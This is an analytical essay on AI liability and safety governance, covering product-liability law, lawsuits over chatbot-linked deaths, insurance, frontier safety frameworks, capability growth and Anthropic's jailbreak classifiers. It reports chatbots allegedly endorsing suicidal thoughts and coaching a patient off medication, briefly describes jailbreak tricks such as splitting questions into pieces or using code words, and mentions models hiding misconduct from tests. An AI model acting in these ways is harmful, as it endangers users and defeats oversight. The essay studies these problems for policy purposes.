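Developers can't protect themselves by not reading the research. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, relying on medical papers going back decades.

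### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, although free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm.

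The directive also makes the case easier to prove:

1. The claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
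3. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. If the technology is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Disclosure could matter most for user logs and internal test results, which outsiders rarely see.

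A developer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. The standard is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. When the European Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the older directive in 1997, its Advocate General gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal. A European manufacturer might reasonably miss that study, but an AI developer would struggle to argue that it could not have found sycophancy papers that anyone can read online in English, some of them written by developers' own staff.

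This defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so a published test weakens it more than a published warning does. A developer whose model concealed its misconduct from every known test would have a fairly good defence, even if researchers had warned about scheming for years. For software, the relevant period also continues for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that runs and updates a chatbot on its own servers has to keep up with findings that appear after the launch.

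### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She claimed that the app was defective and that the defendants had been negligent, failed to warn users, and deceived people into believing the characters were real.

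On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of these claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

Research helped the complaint, which quoted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google. The paper warned that people read meaning and intent into text that a language model produces. Conway drew on that warning when she described the alleged defect, which was that the chatbots' human manner led Sewell to see too much meaning in what they wrote.

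The complaint also alleged that Google's staff had studied the dangers of LaMDA, the model on which Character.AI was supposedly built. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting the startup, a claim that requires proof of actual knowledge. Conway held that the internal reports, if accurately described, could show that Google knew the product was defective.

According to the complaint, the founders of Character Technologies wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, while they worked at Google, but Google refused on safety and fairness grounds. They then left and started their own company, which later ran on Google's cloud computers. If that is right, one company's caution delayed the product by only about a year, which fits the uneven-adoption argument.

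Conway also ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks and chatbots with human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas or expressions. She was not prepared to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech at that stage. Sycophancy is hard to classify under this distinction because a flattering manner looks like a design choice, but a developer could call any particular flattering answer an expression.

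In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia, so no jury weighed the research. ABC 17 News reports that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not available at the time. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement can be expensive enough to change a company's behaviour, but it doesn't establish how much care the law requires of other developers. Even when Garcia was winning, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like hers might offer false hope, or that such lawsuits might extinguish the AI industry.

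### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his suicide. *Raine v. OpenAI* includes claims of negligence and strict product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the strict liability claim depends on whether ChatGPT was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. California also lets claimants argue that a design's risks outweigh its benefits. Research showing a safer design would be more useful for that argument.

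In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). His order was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the order put the cases on hold until a trial judge took over. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). These alleged failures are close to those OpenAI measured in its October 2025 tests.

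On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged, and whistleblowers' warnings as evidence that it should have known about the dangers. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A state that sues over false claims of safety usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular person's death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

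OpenAI disputes that product law applies at all. In three Florida suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbot makers aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Other federal judges don't have to follow Conway's ruling, so the question remains open even in Florida.

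### What an outside audit is worth in California

A developer that pays for an outside audit would like some protection from lawsuits in return. An early version of California's SB 813 seemed to offer it. The law firm Pillsbury told clients to assess whether certification could give them an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the claimant proves their case.

The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives developers much less. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. California will designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations", and a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the requirements. No developer has to hire an auditor. Auditors may charge market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive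 of, the action". The law also does not make a developer liable solely for failing to meet a standard.

A jury can therefore give an audit some weight without treating it as decisive, which is how Hand treated the custom of the tug companies. A developer that passed can still lose if it knew about a danger the auditor missed. This protects well against false assurance, because a complete defence would reward developers for finding the easiest standard. But giving audits only limited weight also gives developers less reason to pay for one. Claimants may try to use the law against a developer that could have had an audit and chose not to, but its text mentions only audits that took place.

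### How insurers made boilers safer

Insurers have a reason to inspect a product before anyone gets hurt, since they pay for the accidents. Steam boilers are the best example. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to study why boilers exploded. Its experiments pointed to ordinary causes, such as low water and weak plates, rather than the mysterious gases of popular theories. But boilers kept exploding. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,100 people.

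The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the following year. Its engineers inspected each boiler before the company insured it and again at intervals afterwards. An owner who refused a repair could lose coverage. The company kept records of explosions across the country, so it also learned from accidents at factories it didn't insure.

Inspection had limits. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack hidden inside an overlapping riveted seam, where an inspector could not see it. Massachusetts wrote its own boiler rules two years later and Ohio followed, which left manufacturers worried that every state would demand a different boiler. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers formed a committee in 1911 to write a single code, and adopted the 1914 edition in early 1915. The code set the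 highest pressure at which a boiler could run:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{T \times t \times E}{R \times F}$$

Here $T$ is the strength of the steel, $t$ its thickness, $E$ the seam's strength as a fraction of the solid plate's, $R$ the boiler's inside radius and $F$ a safety factor of 5. A boiler with a 30-inch radius, made of half-inch steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch and a seam 80% as strong as the plate, could run at up to about 147 pounds per square inch. Its calculated bursting pressure was about 733. The code also banned overlapping lengthwise seams on larger boilers, so owners no longer had to rely on inspectors to find hidden cracks in them.

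As states and cities adopted the code, they made inspections compulsory and often accepted the insurers' inspectors. Nearly 80 years after the Franklin Institute's experiments, boiler safety finally had all five links of conversion, from the research to the loss of insurance or a permit.

### Insurance for AI in 2026

Some insurers have started to avoid covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business with one of these exclusions in its general liability policy may itself have to pay for harm from a chatbot. The insurer W.R. Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI. An exclusion may discourage a hospital from buying a chatbot, but an insurer that doesn't cover the chatbot has no reason to inspect it.

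Other companies are trying something closer to the Hartford model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1 and regular tests for faults such as leaked data and invented answers. Whether this works like boiler insurance depends on who pays when an agent that passed the tests causes harm, because a company that sets the standard but bears none of the losses has less reason to be strict.

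AI also poses two problems for insurers that boilers did not. The first is that thousands of customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a million-dollar claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will almost never see more than 140. If they all come from a single fault in a shared model, the average is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of 10,000 claims totaling 10 billion dollars. The second problem is that past losses are a poor guide to future ones when the developer replaces the model every few months.

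### Proving what caused the harm

People who sue over an injury from a product generally have to show that the product more likely than not caused it. Suppose using a chatbot raises the rate of some injury from 10 to 15 cases per 100,000 people. The chatbot would cause a third of the injuries among its users, but none of the injured users could win on these statistics alone, because each injury had a two-thirds chance of happening anyway. The statistics would be enough only if the rate more than doubled.

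Chat logs can provide better evidence about an individual. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o designed the schedule for stopping. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports the New York Times's finding that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. Few asbestos victims had a record like that. Her parents still have to show that a better model would have led her to act differently. Experts could test part of this by repeatedly sending her messages to the old model and a newer one, but only if OpenAI kept the old model after retiring it.

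Under a California law signed in October 2025, defendants can't argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. When an AI agent causes harm, claimants may not even know whom to sue. *How to Count AIs* points out that a single agent may consist of several copies running on different models, and argues that the law must tie each action to a person or company.

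Developers will take these difficulties into account. The safeguard in the earlier example prevents 90 million dollars a year in losses to other people, but it is worth its cost to the developer only if it reduces what the developer pays in lawsuits by at least 30 million a year. If victims recover less than a third of their losses, the developer still does better without the safeguard.

### Harm that money can't repair

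Damages come too late for the person who died, although they may protect others. Courts can sometimes act earlier. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco judge to keep her former boyfriend from using ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account a day before she sued, and the judge ordered that it stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But she knew who was threatening her, and someone with only a general fear of a future model would have much more trouble getting a court to block its release.

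Damages cannot cover the largest disasters, and if a disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to sue. Even when there are survivors, a company with assets of 50 billion dollars that causes 5 trillion in harm can pay at most 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 over much smaller claims.

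The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. If an agent's escape did $10 million of damage, and a similar escape had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, a court would add $1 billion to the award. The company would then face the penalty after an accident it can survive and learn from. The weakness is that nobody can measure the 1 in 1,000 chance, and the two sides' experts would give very different estimates.

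### When a company's own research counts against it

Google's internal studies of LaMDA helped Garcia's case against the company. A company that had never studied the risks would have been harder to accuse of actual knowledge. Lawyers might therefore advise companies not to study the risks, or to keep their researchers from writing anything down.

Negligence law partly removes the advantage of ignorance, since a developer is liable for what it should have known. Public research helps because every developer is expected to know about it, whoever paid for it. But a cloud provider or investor accused of aiding and abetting is liable only for what it actually knew, so ignorance protects these companies much better.

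Precise promises carry a similar risk. Wan's parents cite OpenAI's Model Spec, which treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. They argue this shows that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The attorneys general cite an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research. Both sets of lawyers would have had less to cite against a company that published only vague principles.

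This is a real drawback, but ignoring broken promises would make the promises worthless. American courts already have a narrower solution for repairs. Under the federal rules of evidence, a claimant generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the earlier product was defective, because companies might otherwise delay the improvement. Legislators could give similar protection to a safety study if the developer promptly shares it with an outside assessor and acts on the findings. A developer that found a danger and released the product unchanged would get no protection.

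## Can safety rules spread faster than AI capability?

A safety rule that takes three years to spread may apply to AI systems quite unlike those it was written for, because developers replace their models every few months. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-4o before any court had decided whether it was defective. Medicine and the railways also took years to act on what they knew, but their late rules still addressed the danger because surgeons and train crews worked much as they had a decade earlier.

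### From one company's policy to state law

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks by May 2024, when sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul pledged to publish their own. Four more companies joined the pledge later. In December 2025, METR, which had introduced the idea, counted twelve published frameworks.

Most of the new frameworks appeared close to the Seoul pledge's deadline, a summit in Paris in February 2025. METR had counted twelve in March 2025, and the total did not grow for the next nine months. Companies that missed the deadline had little reason to hurry afterwards. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and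 Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

California then required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts, and other states copied it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) describes as modelled on the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers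 offer the same models everywhere.

Starting in January 2028, Illinois will also require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that size, $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue, and far less than the $40 million a year that the safeguard in the earlier example cost. The fine alone would persuade few developers to comply, though an audit that found a violation could also help people who sue the developer.

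### What the frameworks contain

A company can adopt a framework without adopting much of what made the first ones useful. METR's December 2025 review recorded which elements each of the twelve contained:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
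| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Elements that could stop a company from doing what it wants are less common than those that describe good practice. Even the lower counts overstate the real constraints, because four leading companies have since weakened their pledges to pause. METR also found that xAI's framework relied on numerical benchmarks more than most, but xAI introduced these seemingly strict measures as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Guidelight later gave xAI's actual practices a D−.

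SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. A principle the company did not mention got 0%, and exemplary safeguards got 100%. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Meta overtook Google DeepMind between October 2024 and July 2025, although DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in the first round. A company can raise its score by writing a better document, without changing much else. DeepMind objected that the scores left out some of its safety work. SaferAI's head, Siméon Campos, thought writing plans down was a big step for many companies, but many of the plans were still far from adequate.

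The state laws make it riskier for developers to ignore a published plan, but let them write the plan themselves. SB 53 does not set the thresholds, and a developer can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached yet. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

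### How much capability grows in the meantime

METR also produces the best-known measure of how fast AI agents improve. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ measures how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. METR calls $h$ the model's *time horizon*, which is the value of $t$ at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour.

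In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates that rely on newer models are closer to four months. If capability doubles every $d$ months and a rule takes $T$ months to spread, capability grows in that time by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}$$

In the 27 months from the first framework to METR's count in December 2025, AI capability would grow about 14-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 108-fold if it doubled every four. In the 18 months between the signing of the Illinois law and its first audits, it would grow 6-fold or 23-fold. The number of frameworks grew 12-fold in those 27 months, but this isn't comparable to growth in capability, because a count of companies stops growing once everyone has joined, and twelve frameworks don't protect anyone twelve times as well as one.

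A model with a horizon 14 times as long is not 14 times as dangerous either. METR's tasks have clear goals, and nobody tries to stop the model from reaching them. Danger also tends to increase in steps. A model that can do most of a cyberattack may be little use to an amateur who can't do the rest, until a small improvement makes it very useful. The horizon also doesn't measure what the model is inclined to do or which safeguards are in place.

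The growth factor works better as a rough guide to how much the technology a rule covers will have changed by the time the rule applies. Some rules hardly become outdated. For example, a ban on fake nudes is just as useful when image generators improve. Tests become outdated much faster, because a set of questions written for chatbots can't show whether an agent that works alone for hours will try to leave its test environment.

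### Four months from paper to product

One safeguard went from research to a product within about one doubling. In January 2025 Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described filters that keep a model from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's researchers built them in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the model may and may not discuss. High-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but purifying restricted chemicals is not.
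2. They had a language model without the usual safety training write requests and replies for each category.
3. They translated and reworded these examples, disguised them with known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks.
4. They trained two classifiers on the results. One checks what the user writes. The other checks the reply as the model produces it, and can cut it off partway through.

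In automated tests, a model with these filters refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Running the model took 23.7% more computing power, and it refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. The researchers had invited 405 people to attack an earlier, much stricter prototype, and offered up to 15,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer nearly every forbidden question in a field. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one of the company's bounty programmes did turn up a universal jailbreak.

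Anthropic put the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 that May, less than four months after the paper. It wanted to develop and test the protections before it had to rely on them. Mrinank Sharma and Meg Tong, the first two names on the classifier paper, were also the first two on the 2023 sycophancy study. OpenAI added a sycophancy test to its release process 22 months after that study. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Sharma and Tong worked at Anthropic and could give the classifiers directly to colleagues.

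*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that extra computing and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the first version. A year earlier, the system's inventors had written that its overhead was low enough for deployment. Attackers had also learned to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model answer in code words that only someone who had read the question could understand.

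To catch these tricks, the researchers trained one classifier to read both sides of the conversation, which made the filter use about 50% more computing power. They then added a much lighter first check that reads the model's internal activity and passes only suspicious conversations to the stronger classifier. The final system adds about 1% to the computing power needed to run the model and flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If a company spent $1 billion a year running its models and screened everything, the filter's cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million. Wrongful refusals per million harmless requests would fall from about 3,800 to 500. In 1,700 hours of further attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak, although experts had broken an intermediate version.

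More capable models brought the false alarms back. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's filter diverted almost every biology question to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" set off the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the launch for weeks or months while researchers refined the filter. By August, after rewriting the constitution, Anthropic had reduced these diversions by about 85%.

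Customers had pushed for this. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that directs users' requests to different models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that in September the company also cut interruptions from its cybersecurity filters by about 60%, partly by letting the model look for software flaws that it had previously refused to look for. So the improvement came from both a more precise filter and a looser rule.

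### Why some safeguards spread quickly

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers set out five attributes that help an innovation spread. The table applies them to the classifiers, the sycophancy tests available in 2023, and a pause in training.

| Attribute | Classifiers | Sycophancy tests | A pause in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage over what people do now | Let a company release a model it might otherwise hold back | Little commercial benefit | Costly unless rivals pause too |
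| Compatibility with existing work | Fit around a finished model | Fit beside other tests | Disrupts the whole schedule |
| Complexity (less is better) | Rules in plain language, but hard to tune | Simple | Easy to describe, hard to end |
| Trialability, or how easily people can try it first | Can run on real traffic without blocking anything | Free to download | Hard to try on a small scale |
| Observability of the results | Counts of jailbreaks and refusals | A score | An accident that doesn't happen |

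The sycophancy tests did well on every criterion except relative advantage, which suggests that relative advantage mattered most and supports the incentive explanation. The classifiers protected the public and also let Anthropic sell its models sooner. This is a form of risk compensation, since Anthropic would probably have delayed Fable 5 if it had no classifiers, but customers could not easily use the model's most dangerous abilities.

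A table like this is easy to fill in once we know which innovations spread. A fairer test of Rogers's list would be to rate a dozen new safeguards now and check in two years which ones developers use.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and gave companies two years to prepare for its duties on high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. The Act left most of the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can generally assume it complies. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

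In July 2026, days before the duties were due to begin, an amending law postponed them. Most now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules start in August 2028. The delay to December 2027 is 16 months. In that time, capability would grow about 5-fold if it doubled every seven months, and 16-fold if it doubled every four.

This fits the immaturity explanation, since lawmakers had set a duty and a date before anyone had finished defining how to comply. Without standards, companies would have had to guess, and wrong guesses would have hurt small companies most. But the EU could have started with provisional standards and revised them. Postponing everything also rewards anyone who benefits from late standards, because the duty can't start until the standards are done.

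Another part of the same Act took effect much faster. In July 2026, Anthropic and 190 others signed a code on marking AI-generated content. Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with an invisible watermark in the text it generates. Watermarking methods already existed, and the code set out how companies should use them. A watermark also doesn't inconvenience customers, so it would rate well on most of Rogers's attributes.

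### Models that anyone can download

Most of these rules bind only the leading companies. On broad measures of capability, the best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The gap may be wider for particular dangerous skills, and some open-weight developers may train for the tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Still, four months is shorter than almost any adoption lag in this field.

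Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, a rule covers the leading companies $T$ months later, and an open-weight model has the same ability $L$ months after the closed one. The rule keeps the ability out of general reach for at most $L - T$ months. If $L = 4$ and $T = 18$, people can download a model with the ability 14 months before the rule applies to anyone. If a safeguard is ready in advance, as the classifiers were, $T$ is zero and the rule can keep the ability out of general reach for the full four months.

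After that, the classifiers can't help, because they run on Anthropic's servers and someone who downloads a model doesn't have to run a filter. Five of the six Seoul signatories without a framework are known for open-weight models, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed. State laws might not cover these developers either. The Illinois law applies to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to American Legal Blogger. The other two laws use the same threshold. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took about $6 \times 37 \text{ billion} \times 14.8 \text{ trillion} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token, which is about a thirtieth of the threshold.

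Rules for the leading developers are still worth having. Four months is enough time to repair many of the software flaws that a new model can find, if defenders get to use it first. These rules also cover dangers that don't depend on public release, such as agents escaping during training. But a rule meant to keep an ability away from criminals permanently has to cover open-weight developers too.

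### Shortening the lag

Legislators could write rules that tighten automatically as models improve. Europe's Code does this by requiring developers to define a level of risk that their model hasn't reached, so a developer that reaches one level must already have described the next. A fixed threshold for computing power becomes looser as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that would have needed $10^{26}$ operations needs only about $10^{25}$ two years later, and the law no longer covers it even though it is just as capable. A threshold based on tested abilities would avoid this, but it would be less reliable for models that recognise when they are being tested.

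AI could also speed up safety research, as it already does for the classifiers, where language models write most of the training examples and many of the attacks. But research is only part of the lag. Suppose a rule takes 6 months of research and another 18 for companies and legislators to agree on it and phase it in. Making the research ten times faster cuts the total only from 24 months to 18.6. If the same automation shortens capability's doubling time from four months to three, capability grows about 74-fold in those 18.6 months, compared with 64-fold in the original 24. Automated safety research therefore helps most with safeguards that a company can adopt without waiting for anyone else.

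Common commitments can remove some of the time that companies spend waiting for each other. President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. The single page asks for four layers of oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Business Standard's *US AI accord*:

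- controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Fewer companies signed the Accord than made the Seoul pledge, and none of the Chinese companies that make the leading open-weight models signed it. The Accord does specify who inside each company has to make sure that problems get fixed, but it has no thresholds, no common auditor or testing method, and no penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

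The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and those meetings could matter more than the Accord's text. Like the Accord, the nuclear industry's self-policing body began without legal power, and it worked partly because an insurer and a regulator backed it. The Accord has neither so far, but its successor might, since a new federal task force was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, or by about the start of February 2027. The common capability limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November would add thresholds, if the companies ever agreed on where to set them.

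### Signs that rules are catching up

Dividing the adoption lag by the doubling time gives the number of times capability doubles while a rule spreads. This is a better measure of whether rules are catching up than the number of signatures or published frameworks. Suppose the lag fell from 24 months to 12 while the doubling time fell from seven months to four. Rules would spread twice as fast, but the number of doublings would fall only from 3.4 to 3. For a fair measure, researchers would have to choose which findings to track in advance and include those that nobody acted on, since a list of successes would make the lag look short.

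Another sign would be that developers usually have a safeguard working before a model needs it. Anthropic managed this with the classifiers in 2025, but OpenAI did not with its training environments in 2026. Illinois's auditors could check such cases from 2028 by comparing the date a model crossed a threshold with the date its safeguards passed their tests. The evidence would be more convincing if the developer had not moved the threshold, and if the companies behind the best open-weight models had started to set thresholds too.
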